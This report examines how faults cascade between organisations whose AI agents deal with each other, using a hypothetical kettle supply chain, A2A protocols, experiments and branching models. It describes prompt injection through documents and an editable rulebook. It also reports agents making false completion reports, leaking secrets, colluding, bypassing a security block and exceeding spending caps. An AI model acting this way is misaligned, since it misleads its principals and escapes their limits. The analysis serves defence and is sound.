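# Cascading incidents between organisations whose AI agents deal with each other

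## How agents of different organisations come to deal with each other

Companies have connected their ordering, shipping and payment systems to those of other companies for decades. Some now use AI agents to handle these connections. An agent here is a large language model with software that lets it plan a step, act through a tool, observe the result and repeat. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, defines agents by this loop. A conventional reordering program sends an order when stock falls below a level that a programmer chose. An agent with the same job can compare suppliers, write to them, negotiate a delivery date and try another supplier if the first one refuses, without anyone specifying the sequence beforehand.

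Once agents of different companies deal with each other, a fault in one company can spread to another in a new way. A cascading incident is a failure that starts in one organisation, causes a failure in a second and spreads from there. The easiest way to see how this could happen is to follow a single order.

### One order through four companies

In a hypothetical supply chain, a retailer of kitchen goods runs a purchasing agent, a kettle manufacturer runs a sales agent, a carrier runs a booking agent, and a payment provider moves the money. Each agent has a principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The purchasing agent's principal is the retailer. To the retailer, the manufacturer's sales agent is a counterparty agent, meaning one that acts for a different principal in the same dealing.

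The purchasing agent can buy things only because the retailer's head of buying has given it a delegation, a grant of authority to act. The delegation is a digital credential that lets the agent buy only kitchen goods, only from approved suppliers, and for at most $50,000 an order. The head of buying does not look at each order. This is a standing delegation, meaning it stays in force until somebody withdraws it. If the purchasing agent started a helper agent to collect quotes and gave it part of this authority, that would be a sub-delegation.

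The retailer's agent checks how many kettles are left by reading the retailer's own stock database, so no other organisation is involved yet. It does this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications to tools and data sources. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* gives a similar example, in which a shop's inventory agent gets its data through MCP.

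Stock is low, so the purchasing agent has to contact the manufacturer. It does this through a second standard, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that MCP covers how an agent uses a tool, while A2A covers how one agent hands work to another. The manufacturer publishes an Agent Card, a small file at a fixed place on its website that lists who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how callers must authenticate. The purchasing agent fetches the card and opens a task, here a request to quote for 2,000 kettles in three weeks. A task has an identifier, a history and a state such as "working", "input required" or "completed". The sales agent sets the state to "input required" and asks whether the retailer will take the goods in two loads. After the retailer's agent answers, the sales agent returns a quote of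 $18 a kettle, or $36,000 in total. The retailer can observe only the card, the task and its changes of state. A2A assumes that the other agent is opaque, so the model, memory, tools and plan behind the quote stay hidden.

The manufacturer wants to know whether the purchasing agent may spend $36,000. Authentication under the card's rules establishes which system is calling, but not that the head of buying gave that system a budget. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) reports a version of this gap at the cloud data company Eon, where A2A did not carry the identity of the person who was asking. The manufacturer must learn the purchasing agent's limits another way, perhaps from a contract, or take the order on trust. A2A's documentation speaks of "delegating" work, which can mislead, because handing the sales agent a task gives it no authority to act for the retailer.

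When the purchasing agent accepts the quote, it makes a commitment, an act on which a counterparty relies. The manufacturer reserves a production line, buys steel and, through its sales agent, books two trucks with the carrier's booking agent. The booking is a second commitment that depends on the first. A2A standardises four objects (the card, the task, the message and the artifact, which is whatever the task produced), and none of them is a contract. If the purchasing agent tries to cancel a task that the sales agent has already marked as completed, the protocol returns an error. To cancel after that, the retailer needs the manufacturer's cooperation, a dispute clause or a court, and Reid and colleagues point out that all of these work at human or legal speed.

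The last step is payment, and PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Could Make Net 30 Obsolete* (2026) reports that companies still mostly trade on "net 30" terms, with payment due thirty days after the invoice. Suppose this retailer has arranged faster payment, so that its payment provider pays the manufacturer as soon as the carrier's booking agent reports the kettles loaded. A message from a company the retailer did not hire then triggers the payment. For card purchases, agent payment schemes now supply some of the missing proof of authority. Reid and colleagues describe Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets holders of certain Commonwealth Bank and Westpac cards authorise an agent to complete a purchase. The merchant, the merchant's bank and the card issuer can each recognise that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched comparable systems over the same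 period.

### What counts as a cascade

Suppose the retailer's stock database stops updating one evening. The purchasing agent checks it every hour, finds the same low figure each time and orders another 2,000 kettles. By morning it has placed ten orders, each for $36,000, which is within the limit, and each with a valid credential.

If a clerk at the manufacturer notices and telephones, the fault ends there. If the sales agent accepts all ten, the manufacturer takes its production line off another customer's order and books twenty trucks. That customer goes without, and the carrier, short of vehicles, leaves a pharmacy wholesaler's load in the yard. The fault has made one hop, a passage from one organisation to the next, between retailer and manufacturer, and a second between manufacturer and carrier. Nobody attacked anything and no agent exceeded its permissions. (A stale number is only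 one of the things that can travel like this; malicious instructions and mistaken beliefs can too.)

A person with a broken spreadsheet could have done the same, but more slowly and with more colleagues watching. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources concedes in its summary, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), that none of the failures in the Gradient report is entirely new, and attributes the difference to speed, scale and fewer chances for people to step in. Reid and colleagues call some of the failures genuinely new, but for largely the same reasons, so the disagreement seems to be mostly about the word "new". They argue that agents can pass a failure along faster than anyone can intervene, and that one flaw in a specification recurs in every copy of the agent that runs from it.

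Many serious incidents between organisations are not cascades. Suppose an intruder, human or agent, breaks into the manufacturer's server and copies its customer list. The theft may do great harm, but if the manufacturer keeps making and shipping kettles and nobody uses the list against the customers, the incident does not spread beyond the manufacturer. An investigator could call it a cascade only by showing that another organisation failed because the manufacturer did.

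A common-cause failure is harder to distinguish from a cascade. Suppose the retailer, the manufacturer and the carrier all run their agents on the same language model, and the vendor ships an update that makes the model confuse days with months. All three companies get their delivery dates wrong on the same morning. From outside this looks like a very fast cascade, but no company passed anything to another, and it would have happened even if they had never dealt with each other. Disconnecting the retailer's agent would have stopped the kettle orders, but it would do nothing about the bad update. Running different models is the useful precaution against that. Companies may also find it hard to tell how exposed they are. Reid and colleagues expect counterparties to use the same few commercial providers, and a company can neither influence nor observe that choice unless an agreement requires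 disclosure.

A real incident could combine a common-cause failure with a cascade. In one hypothetical from the same report, an attacker compromises a popular tool server that supplies market data or translations to anybody's agent. Within hours, agents at dozens of unrelated organisations are running the attacker's instructions. Reid and colleagues call all of this a cascade. Under the definitions used here, the first victims suffered a common-cause failure, because each received the fault directly from the shared server. The cascade begins when one victim's agent passes the instructions to a partner's agent, which passes them on in turn. Anyone who counts every victim as a hop will overestimate how readily such a fault spreads from one organisation to another.

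### Who governs the link

Who could have stopped the ten orders depends on which rules the companies share. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation deploys every agent, such as the retailer's purchasing agent and a stock-counting agent in its warehouse. The retailer can inspect, alter or switch off either agent, and it trusts them because it knows where they came from.

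Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment with common rules. The companies in the kettle chain might sign an agreement among themselves, or trade through a marketplace whose operator sets the terms. The shared framework has a contractual layer, which covers obligations, liability and disputes, and a technical layer, which covers message formats, identity systems and monitoring. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources compares this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries work within one framework. Each company still governs its own agents, but only the shared framework can control interactions between different companies' agents, for instance through limits and automatic halts.

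In *open environments*, nobody governs the whole system. The purchasing agent finds an unfamiliar manufacturer through a public card, with no marketplace to vouch for it. Reid and colleagues advise companies to assume that any such counterparty may be hostile, even if it seems cooperative at first. A company can restrict its agent to a few tools and a narrow goal. Alternatively, it can give the agent a wide scope but have it deal only with agents that demonstrably follow the same voluntary standards, which the report calls polycentric governance. This would need identity registries and reputation systems, which are still largely immature.

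A company's tier depends on where it chooses to deploy its software, regardless of what that software can do. The same purchasing agent could send the same A2A messages in all three tiers.

The tiers describe agents that interact, but a cascade can also spread between companies whose agents never do. The retailer may have a careful agreement with the manufacturer, and the manufacturer another with the carrier, while the retailer and the carrier have none and nobody governs the whole chain. In the kettle example, the retailer's fault still reached the carrier overnight.

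It is also difficult to test the links in advance. In a 2025 essay, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) noted that no framework then required or even enabled AI laboratories to examine what happens when their agents interact with each other. The Gradient report proposes making joint test exercises a condition of joining a shared framework, which would help at the federated tier but not at the open one.

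### How far deployment has gone

The kettle chain is more advanced than current practice. To describe the situation in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare even within single organisations. Companies had many agents but had not deliberately connected those in different business functions. The main exception was coding tools that start their own helper agents. Agents that dealt with people or documents from outside the company mostly did narrow work, such as extracting data from submitted documents or answering customers' questions from a handbook. The consultations covered only a selection of organisations, so they suggest what was normal but cannot give a rate of adoption.

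In the report's trade examples, only one side uses an agent. Pactum's agents negotiate for Walmart within set parameters, and the suppliers' negotiators are people. HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates by phone and email for operators including DHL, Ryder and Flexport, with carriers whose negotiators are still largely human. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents as already negotiating terms and closing deals at scale, but this could be true even if every agent were dealing with a human salesperson. Writing about payment terms, PYMNTS says only that buyer and supplier agents "may eventually negotiate" with each other.

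One vendor says that companies are supervising their own negotiating agents less. 鲍's *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍* reports an October interview with Vladimir Keil, head of the procurement start-up Lio. Keil says customers begin by approving every round of a negotiation. As they come to trust the system, they let it negotiate alone, first on purchases of a few thousand dollars and later on some worth hundreds of thousands. Engineers stay involved in the largest supply contracts. Keil has a product to sell, and he does not say how many customers are at each stage.

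The adoption figures for A2A are impressive, but they are weak evidence of dealings between companies. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counts organisations that support the standard and claims production use in several industries. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), published when the protocol moved to that foundation in August, names supply chains and financial services among them. But a company can run A2A in production without ever contacting another company's agent. Schifter describes one such case at Eon, where the agents answer questions about customers and cloud inventory and all belong to Eon.

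So far, language-model agents have bargained with each other only in experiments and demonstrations. In Anthropic's Project Deal, as Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026) recounts, agents for 69 employees traded with each other in Slack channels and closed 186 deals, and nobody intervened during the negotiations. The deals covered more than 500 items and totalled a little over $4,000, or about $20 per deal, and one company ran the whole market. In the latest example, from 19 November, Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) presents a consumer's agent that haggles with a hotel's agent in a demonstration environment. Its designers did not trust the language models with the binding step, so ordinary rule-based code compares the buyer's limit with the seller's sealed bid to determine whether a deal is possible. The consumer must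 approve separately before any money moves.

Narrower automated systems from different companies have dealt with each other for much longer. Reid and colleagues mention advertising exchanges that clear in milliseconds and the software that places a South Australian battery's bids in the electricity market. They also say that language-model agents of different principals already meet in open-source projects, where contributors' coding agents work in parallel.

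Agents also meet on companies' public help lines, where companies did not plan for it. Consumers now use general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw, released in January 2026, which can check in for a flight or work through a customer-service system. Consumers need no risk department's permission to use them. An airline or insurer that put a narrow agent on its help line, expecting people to use it, may therefore already be dealing with consumers' agents. It has no agreement with their principals and often cannot tell the agents from human customers.

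## How a fault passes from one organisation's agent to another's

In the kettle example, a stale stock figure reached the manufacturer as ten valid orders. Faults can also pass between companies as false claims, words that each side understands differently, instructions hidden in a document, or tasks missing the limits someone had set. A check that stops one of these usually doesn't stop the others. Most of the evidence on how they work comes from experiments, and the most extensive experiment with agents acting for separate principals is a study led by Salesforce.

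### An experiment with separate principals

In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 2,500 recorded runs in which several agents had to finish a task together. Each agent ran in its own container, an isolated software environment holding its private documents, tools and credentials, and a brief on whom it worked for. Agents could not open each other's files, but they could find each other in a directory, send messages and wait for replies. The lead agent could also hand in the finished work. The agents were Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, commercial coding tools running on recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

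The researchers invented 488 scenarios. In 374 of them, the principals share a goal. Most of these are legal jobs in which a lead agent assembles a document from papers held by several specialists. In another 56, which cover software releases and security incidents, the principals' interests partly conflict. For instance, one agent has a private memo with instructions to hide a fact that only another agent can prove. In the remaining 58, the principals oppose each other in car sales, auctions, escrow disputes and contract negotiations.

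Shekkizhar and colleagues scored the runs in three layers: what the environment recorded (tool calls, files written), whether the finished work was correct, and how well each agent's messages served its own principal. The scores can differ between layers. In one scenario, a vendor and a client settled a dispute over poor service, and both filed the same $24,000 credit. The settlement passed all ten checks on the finished work, so a vendor that read only the settlement would have thought its agent had done well. But the agent had told the client what the vendor privately believed had caused one incident, which its instructions prohibited, and it scored 4 out of 10 for disclosure.

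The researchers identified 20 kinds of failure in these runs and sorted them into four groups. Agents failed to find or properly brief each other (five kinds), worked from wrong or mismatched records (five), did not check claims or act on contradictions (four), and acted against their principal or the rules (six). The researchers used software for much of the tagging and checked the consequential tags by hand, but they say they may have missed other failures.

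### False claims

Suppose the manufacturer's sales agent writes that 2,000 kettles are in the warehouse when there are only 200. The retailer's purchasing agent records the figure as fact, turns down a second supplier and promises a hotel chain that the kettles will arrive on Friday. The error reaches the hotel chain's agent as a promise from the retailer, with no sign that the promise depends on the manufacturer's stock figure.

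A fault can spread this way without any agent lying. In the Salesforce-led study, some lead agents stated in finished legal documents that a paper had not been provided, although another agent in the directory held it and they had never asked for it. Whether they asked depended mostly on whether the task's wording named the papers that the other agents held. Agents also made false claims about what they could do. After its built-in browsing tool failed, one agent reported that it had no web access, although it could reach the web through its command line. When an agent made this mistake, the rest of its group tended to accept the claim and stop trying.

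No agent in any of the study's runs went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes redid a calculation. They also noticed contradictions, but often did nothing useful about them. One shopping agent wanted eight tents, and the merchant's agent claimed that only two were left, although the merchant had 40. The shopping agent pointed out that a public dispatch record contradicted the claim, received the same answer again and gave up on the purchase.

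Part of this result may come from the design of the scenarios, in which no agent could finish alone. In some of them, only one agent could reach the web, so the others could not have fetched the page themselves, although they could have asked for better evidence.

The finding also cannot be used to estimate how often such failures happen in real business. Shekkizhar and colleagues limit their claims to which failures occur, and they could not fully separate the effect of each model from that of the tool it ran in. They chose scenarios to expose failures and ran each one under several configurations, so the 2,500 runs are not independent. Nearly half the scenarios are legal tasks, and in at least one of these the "separate" agents belonged to the same client team. The study does not show how often a real purchasing agent receives a false claim, or how many companies already instruct their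 agents to verify such claims. It does support the narrower conclusion that several current models do not check claims on their own initiative, so a company that wants checking has to build it in.

Agents did check where the workflow forced them to. In one scenario, a release agent had to run a numerical comparison on a file before approving it. The first version failed, and the agent approved the release only after later versions passed. In the kettle example, an equivalent rule would stop the purchasing agent from confirming a delivery date until ordinary software had read the manufacturer's stock record. Asking a second agent helps only if it has a different source. One coordinator in the study filed an answer because its peers had quoted four news outlets that agreed, but it did not open any of the four itself. The answer was right, but the coordinator had only its peers' word that the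 quotations existed.

### Words with two meanings

Two companies can also mislead each other without either making a false statement. The retailer's agent asks for kettles with a "deadline" of 14 November, meaning they must be in its warehouse by then. In the manufacturer's order system, "deadline" means the date goods leave the factory. The sales agent copies the date across, agrees to the deadline and books trucks for the evening of the 14th. The kettles arrive on the 16th. The manufacturer's records show the order as fulfilled on time, and the retailer learns of the delay when it finds a warehouse bay empty.

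"Authorised" is a riskier word. It can mean that a system may connect, that a manager likes an idea, or that a company has agreed to pay. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and LMU Munich, tested ten models in each of five small simulated workplaces and observed how one of these meanings can turn into another. In one run, a finance manager says they are personally inclined to support an 18% discount that the pricing committee has not approved. A summary of the meeting leaves out this qualification, the customer database then lists the discount as reviewed, and the final email to the customer describes it as approved.

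Across 150 runs, 38 final emails misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. This error most often began in the database's status field, perhaps because a short status label has no room for "one manager is in favour". Later steps caught 60 of the 96 cases where wrong information appeared during a handoff. All of these agents worked for one simulated company, so the experiment shows meaning changing as agents pass a message along, but does not test two companies whose definitions differ from the start. However, the faulty emails went to a customer, and a customer's agent would have had no committee minutes to check them against.

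The agents need to exchange what the word "deadline" commits them to: 2,000 kettles at the retailer's warehouse door by 5 p.m. on 14 November. If they only repeated the word, both would confirm "deadline 14 November" and miss the problem. For an approval, they need to state who approved what amount and where the record is. Some agents in the Salesforce-led study did something similar. Before filing a contract, one buyer's agent listed the dates, the monthly amount and the discount so that both copies would match line by line. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that nothing in the protocol required this.

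This kind of fault may be difficult to remove completely. Ma and colleagues had AI agents diagnose and repair all five workflows, then ran each repaired version 20 times. The targeted failure disappeared from four of them, but the customer email was still wrong in 3 of 20 runs. The test was small and used only one model, so the difference between 3 and 0 may not mean much.

### Instructions hidden in content

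A language model receives its principal's instructions and the documents it is working on as one stream of text. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model therefore has no dependable way to tell an instruction from data, and that this is a structural weakness rather than a fixable bug. Suppose an outsider adds an instruction to a product sheet, addressed to any agent that reads it. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection. When the retailer's purchasing agent opens the sheet to check a voltage, it treats the instruction as though the head of buying had written it, and acts on it with the retailer's credentials. It might send out customer data, approve a supplier, or copy the instruction into its next message to the manufacturer, whose agent would then receive it from a regular customer.

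Attempts to plant instructions for agents are common where agents read strangers' writing. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) covers 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from the network's first 72 hours and identifies 506 posts, about 2.6%, with embedded instructions for agents that read them. One account wrote 60 of these, nearly all duplicates, which asked for upvotes and followers. In *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, an article from the two researchers' institute, Simula, Riegler says people had instructed the most prolific manipulators to behave as they did.

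Riegler and Gautam call such techniques effective, but they counted attempts and did not measure how many agents obeyed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* cites the same count and describes a cascade in which one injection spreads through the whole network, because each bot's output becomes another's input. That could happen, but 506 posts do not show that any agent passed an instruction on. There is better evidence that agents act on what strangers post. The Decoder reports that researchers at Zenity Labs posted links on Moltbook to their own harmless website, and more than 1,000 distinct agent endpoints visited it within a week. This does not show that agents would hand over money, and the same researchers found that crude injected commands did not work.

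Shapira and colleagues looked more closely at what agents do with material from other people and other agents. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, software that some consumers also use. Each agent had its own virtual machine with storage, an email account and the ability to run commands. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, and they talked to people and to each other on Discord chat servers. Each had an owner, but anyone in the study could write to it. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents fail. The study was meant to show that particular failures can happen, so it gives no failure rates.

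One episode came close to a cascade. A researcher who did not own the agent Ash persuaded it to keep a link to a shared rulebook that the researcher could still edit. New rules later appeared in the rulebook, and Ash complied when the researcher reminded it of them. It removed people from the chat server and emailed another agent, Flux, to try to make it shut down. Ash also shared the link with a third agent, Jarvis, although neither the researcher nor the rulebook had told it to. The paper does not describe Jarvis obeying the rules.

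False alarms spread too. In a test after the two weeks, a researcher posing as Ash's owner gave it a fabricated accusation against a named person and told it to warn everyone. Ash emailed its contacts, and within minutes several of them were asking the researcher about the accusation.

The longest exchange began when a researcher who did not own the agents told Ash and Flux, without using hidden text, to respond to each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question. Nobody had told them when to stop, and they continued for at least nine days. They used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. That is a modest amount, roughly the length of a short novel. They also designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux set up a recurring job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. An earlier attempt to start a loop failed when Flux ended the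 conversation after about six minutes.

Agents also passed useful information to each other. Doug, which had learned to download research papers, taught the method to Mira. When some of the commands failed on Mira's machine, Mira tested alternatives until one worked. This is more checking than the Salesforce-led study found, possibly because a bad command fails visibly when run, while a bad fact can go unnoticed in a record. Doug later warned Mira about a researcher who was making suspicious requests to both of them, and Mira agreed to be more careful. Their agreement was less helpful when an email claimed that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. Both rejected the claim and treated each other's answer as support, but they had checked it by asking the account that might have been hijacked. Doug and Mira had the same owner, so none of this shows how agents of rival companies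 would treat each other's advice.

Models sometimes refuse, as when one agent in the study rejected repeated attempts to make it broadcast hidden instructions to other agents. But a company cannot rely on refusals if the weakness is structural, so checks outside the model are safer. Software can prevent an agent that has just read an outside document from sending data or approving a payment until a separate system or a person agrees. It can also give the agent a fixed copy of any outside document, which would have stopped the attack that used the editable rulebook. The same rules have to apply to messages from trusted partners, since a partner's agent may be repeating something it read elsewhere.

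### Commitments that others build on

A mistaken order can do damage even when the receiving agent checks everything it can. The ten kettle orders were valid, so the manufacturer booked trucks for them, and the carrier might then hire a subcontractor, who gives up other work. The retailer's error has then left each company with its own costs and a new commitment to another company, and correcting the stock database the next morning doesn't undo them.

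No experiment described here used real goods or subcontractors, so the evidence on this route is indirect. In the Salesforce-led study, lead agents routinely handed in their work before another agent had answered a question they had sent, and they did so more often in larger teams. A sales agent that worked this way would promise the kettles before the carrier had confirmed any trucks.

Agents can also report work as finished when it is not. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its own email software and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner found the email still in the online mailbox. Shapira and colleagues warn that such reports create a false record that people and other software may base their next decisions on. In the kettle chain, one false report that the goods are loaded would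 release $36,000.

Even when one agent spots the danger, its objection may not stop another agent from going ahead. In a software-release scenario from the Salesforce-led study, a security agent could not rule out a malicious component in the release, so it filed a decision to block it. The release agent, which had private instructions to cover up the problem, withheld the relevant file and approved the release anyway. The block was only recorded, and to work as a check it would have had to technically prevent the release.

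Asking the purchasing agent to confirm the ten kettle orders would not help, because it would read the same stale database and confirm them. The manufacturer needs confirmation from another source, such as a named person in the retailer's buying department. It could seek this only for orders that are expensive to reverse or that repeat an earlier one within hours. It could also commit in stages, by holding a production slot for a day before it buys the steel. Both precautions take time, and companies adopt agents partly to save time, so a manufacturer would probably not apply them to every order.

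### Limits lost when an agent hands on a task

Suppose the retailer's purchasing agent starts a helper agent, gives it part of its authority and writes "get 2,000 kettles by 14 November", leaving out the list of approved suppliers. The helper orders from a cheap factory that is not on the list. The order looks valid, so the factory starts work. Shekkizhar and colleagues, who call this scope distortion, found agents dropping, narrowing or broadening price ceilings, caps on renewals and approval requirements when they passed tasks on.

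Ma and colleagues measured something similar with confidential information. In their simulated company, an employee asks one agent for information, and that agent passes the request to a specialist agent that can read restricted records. The specialist should release only what the employee may see. In 70 of 90 runs, restricted information reached the employee. The specialist had a channel for asking what the employee was allowed to see, but it never did. The first agent forwarded 70 of the 73 improper disclosures it received.

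Agents can also exceed a shared limit while each stays within its own. In another of the simulated workplaces, five service agents deal in turn with the same customer, and each may pay compensation up to a set amount. The company also caps the customer's total at $40 a quarter. Together, the agents broke the cap in 47 of 60 runs. When the researchers increased the pressure to meet performance targets, the agents paid more and checked the payment history less often. The retailer would face the same problem if it started ten helpers and each placed a $36,000 order.

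Both repairs worked in these tests. The researchers changed the first workflow so that the employee's own permissions accompanied the request, and in 20 new runs the specialist answered every time and disclosed nothing improper. The repaired compensation workflow also stayed within its cap in all 20 runs. But one company owned every agent and could rewrite the whole workflow. Between companies, the limit would have to be part of a credential that the other company's software can read and that no helper can widen. A cap on total spending would need a running total that includes every helper's orders.

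Agents can break their principal's terms without delegating anything, most obviously when they negotiate. The Salesforce-led study included 180 runs of contract negotiations between buyers and sellers. In 73 of the 175 valid agreements, the two sides filed matching contracts but missed a deal that would have left at least one of them better off and neither worse off. Negotiations that divided the work among four agents scored lower than those with two.

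Shekkizhar and colleagues give the most detail about breaches involving secrets. In a lease negotiation, the seller's agent confirmed the agreed terms by pasting in its own analysis, including the $350,000 minimum price that its instructions had told it to keep private. The deal passed every check on the finished contract, but the buyer now knew how low the seller would have gone. In a simulated car market, some buyers' agents colluded with rival buyers, but only when their instructions encouraged it. Others refused and called it bid rigging. The compensation cap is a clearer example of agents actually exceeding a budget, although nobody was bargaining over it.

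Companies can protect a fixed price limit by having ordinary code compare the bids, as in Cognizant's hotel demonstration, and by keeping the limit out of the language model. A model that never receives the minimum price cannot reveal it, and it cannot persuade the code to use a different number.

### Human firms pass on errors too

Each of these routes has a counterpart in ordinary business. Buyers believe suppliers' stock figures, departments use "approved" loosely, and fraudsters send emails that appear to come from the boss. Ma and colleagues drew partly on research into human organisations when they compiled their list of risks, and some of their results resemble how employees behave. Agents reviewing a technical incident wrongly blamed an outside vendor in 1.7% of runs when an intern had suggested this, and in 20% when the suggestion came from a vice-president with power over the reviewer.

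None of the three experimental studies gave the same tasks to people, so we cannot conclude from them that agents check less than human staff or pass on more errors. A tired clerk with forty orders to process might also fail to check the stock figure.

Agents still differ from human clerks in some ways. To fool a clerk, a fraudster has to impersonate someone with authority over that clerk, whereas a hidden instruction can work on an agent simply because the agent has read it. A clerk who has not deleted a file usually knows this, so a clerk's false report is more often a lie or a slip. Ash made a false report while apparently following its instructions. A person would also probably have wondered, well before the ninth day, why the conversation with Flux was still going on.

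Reid and colleagues add that language models fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks, misstate their confidence and respond differently to small changes in wording, and that researchers still find these faults hard to characterise. A company's experience of where its staff make mistakes may therefore be a poor guide to where its agents need checks. In the Salesforce-led study, for example, many agents that lacked a document wrote that nobody had provided it, while a new employee would probably have asked the colleague listed as holding such papers.

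Agents also have an advantage over staff, because a company can add a check to their software that applies to every transaction from the same day, which training cannot achieve with people. The repaired workflows at Ma and colleagues' simulated company show how much this can help. However, the kettle manufacturer can add the check only to its own sales agent, and has to rely on the retailer's assurance that the purchasing agent has the same one.

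## Why some faults die out and others spread faster than people can respond

The kettle manufacturer can check every order it receives, but it cannot make its partners do the same. If they don't, a fault might stop after one or two companies, or it might spread through a whole market within minutes. The outcome depends on how many others each company deals with, how often a company adopts a fault that reaches it, and how long the fault takes to pass from one company to the next.

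### A branching model

Suppose each affected organisation deals with *k* others in one hop, and each of those adopts the fault with probability *p*. An affected organisation then passes the fault to *kp* others on average. This average is the reproduction number, *R*, which epidemiologists use for infectious diseases.

If each affected organisation passes the fault to R others on average, the expected total after n hops, counting the first organisation, is 1 + R + R² + … + Rⁿ. If R is below 1, each hop adds fewer organisations than the last, and the total approaches 1/(1 − R). If R is above 1, each hop adds more than the last until few unaffected organisations remain.

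There seem to be no published measurements of k or p between real companies, so these numbers are only illustrative. If k = 5, p = 0.4 and each hop takes 30 seconds, then R = 2. After two minutes, or four hops, the expected total is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 affected organisations. After ten minutes, or 20 hops, the formula gives about two million, which is more companies than most markets contain. In a market of 500 companies that pick their partners at random, a fault that didn't die out early would by then have reached roughly 80% of them and stopped spreading.

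Now suppose the companies check more carefully and p drops to 0.15. R is then 0.75, and the expected total is 4 even if nobody responds. The speed of the human response therefore matters much more when R is above 1 than when it is below.

Agents can push R above 1 even if they are no more gullible than people, because they can deal with more partners. With five partners, R stays below 1 as long as p is under 0.2. If an agent can deal with 50 partners in the time a clerk needs for five, p has to stay under 0.02. Agents also make each hop faster. If a hop took a working day, a fault with the same R of 2 would need four days to affect 31 companies, and by then someone would probably have phoned a partner about it.

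These are averages, and single incidents vary widely. With k = 5 and p = 0.4, about one fault in nine dies out by itself even though R is 2. With p = 0.15, 44% of faults never leave the first organisation, while a few reach far more organisations than the average of four. A company that has had two or three harmless incidents therefore can't conclude that the next one will be harmless.

### Where the model goes wrong

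The branching model assumes that every contact reaches a company that doesn't yet have the fault. In a group of six companies that deal only with each other, at most six can be affected. In a large market, more and more contacts reach companies that already have the fault as it spreads. Once half the market is affected, a fault with an R of 2 spreads to only about one new company, on average, from each affected one. The model is therefore most accurate for the first few hops.

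The model also assumes that every company has the same number of partners, but a payment provider might have 1,000 customers. If a fault has a 15% chance of spreading to each partner (p = 0.15), a fault at an ordinary company with five partners spreads directly to fewer than one other company on average, while a fault at the payment provider spreads directly to 150.

The value of p also varies from fault to fault. A duplicate order with valid credentials will get past most checks, while a garbled one will fail the first. In the model, each company has one independent chance to adopt the fault from each partner, and nothing happens after that. Real companies may hear the same false report repeatedly, or notice the error and correct it.

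### How repeated exposure adds up

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, use an equation that allows for repeated exposure and correction. They studied teams of agents that work on one task in rounds and read some of each other's messages. An agent has adopted an error if its output states the error or depends on it. Let s be the probability that a given agent has adopted the error, and s₁, s₂ and so on the same probability for the agents it reads. After one more round, the agent's probability is:

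(1 − δ)s + (1 − s)[1 − (1 − βs₁)(1 − βs₂)…]

Here δ is the chance that an agent drops the error in a round, and β is the chance that an affected agent passes it to a given reader in a round. The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the affected agents it reads passes the error on. If β is 0.4, an agent that reads one affected agent adopts the error with probability 0.4. With two affected agents this rises to 0.64, and with five to 0.92. So a purchasing agent that accepts one supplier's false report of a port closure 40% of the time would accept it 64% of the time if a second supplier repeated it. The equation treats the two reports as separate attempts even if the second supplier only copied the first.

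The equation also has a threshold. While few agents have the error, it grows if βρ(A) > δ, where ρ(A), the spectral radius, measures how strongly messages connect the team. If every agent reads k others, ρ(A) is k. If agents also drop an error after one round, so that δ = 1, the condition becomes βk > 1, which is the same as R > 1 in the branching model. If agents keep the error for longer, they can pass it on again each round, so it can spread with a much smaller β.

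To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword in one of five agents and counted how many of the others repeated it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each of four network shapes.

| Network shape | β | δ | Share of agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub that exchanges messages with four others | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
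| Chain with some links running both ways | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The codeword was least likely to pass between any two agents when all the agents read one another, but it still reached nearly all of them because each agent could pick it up from many others. If an agent reads four affected colleagues and has a 37% chance of picking up the codeword from each (β = 0.37), it has an 84% chance of adopting it in a single round.

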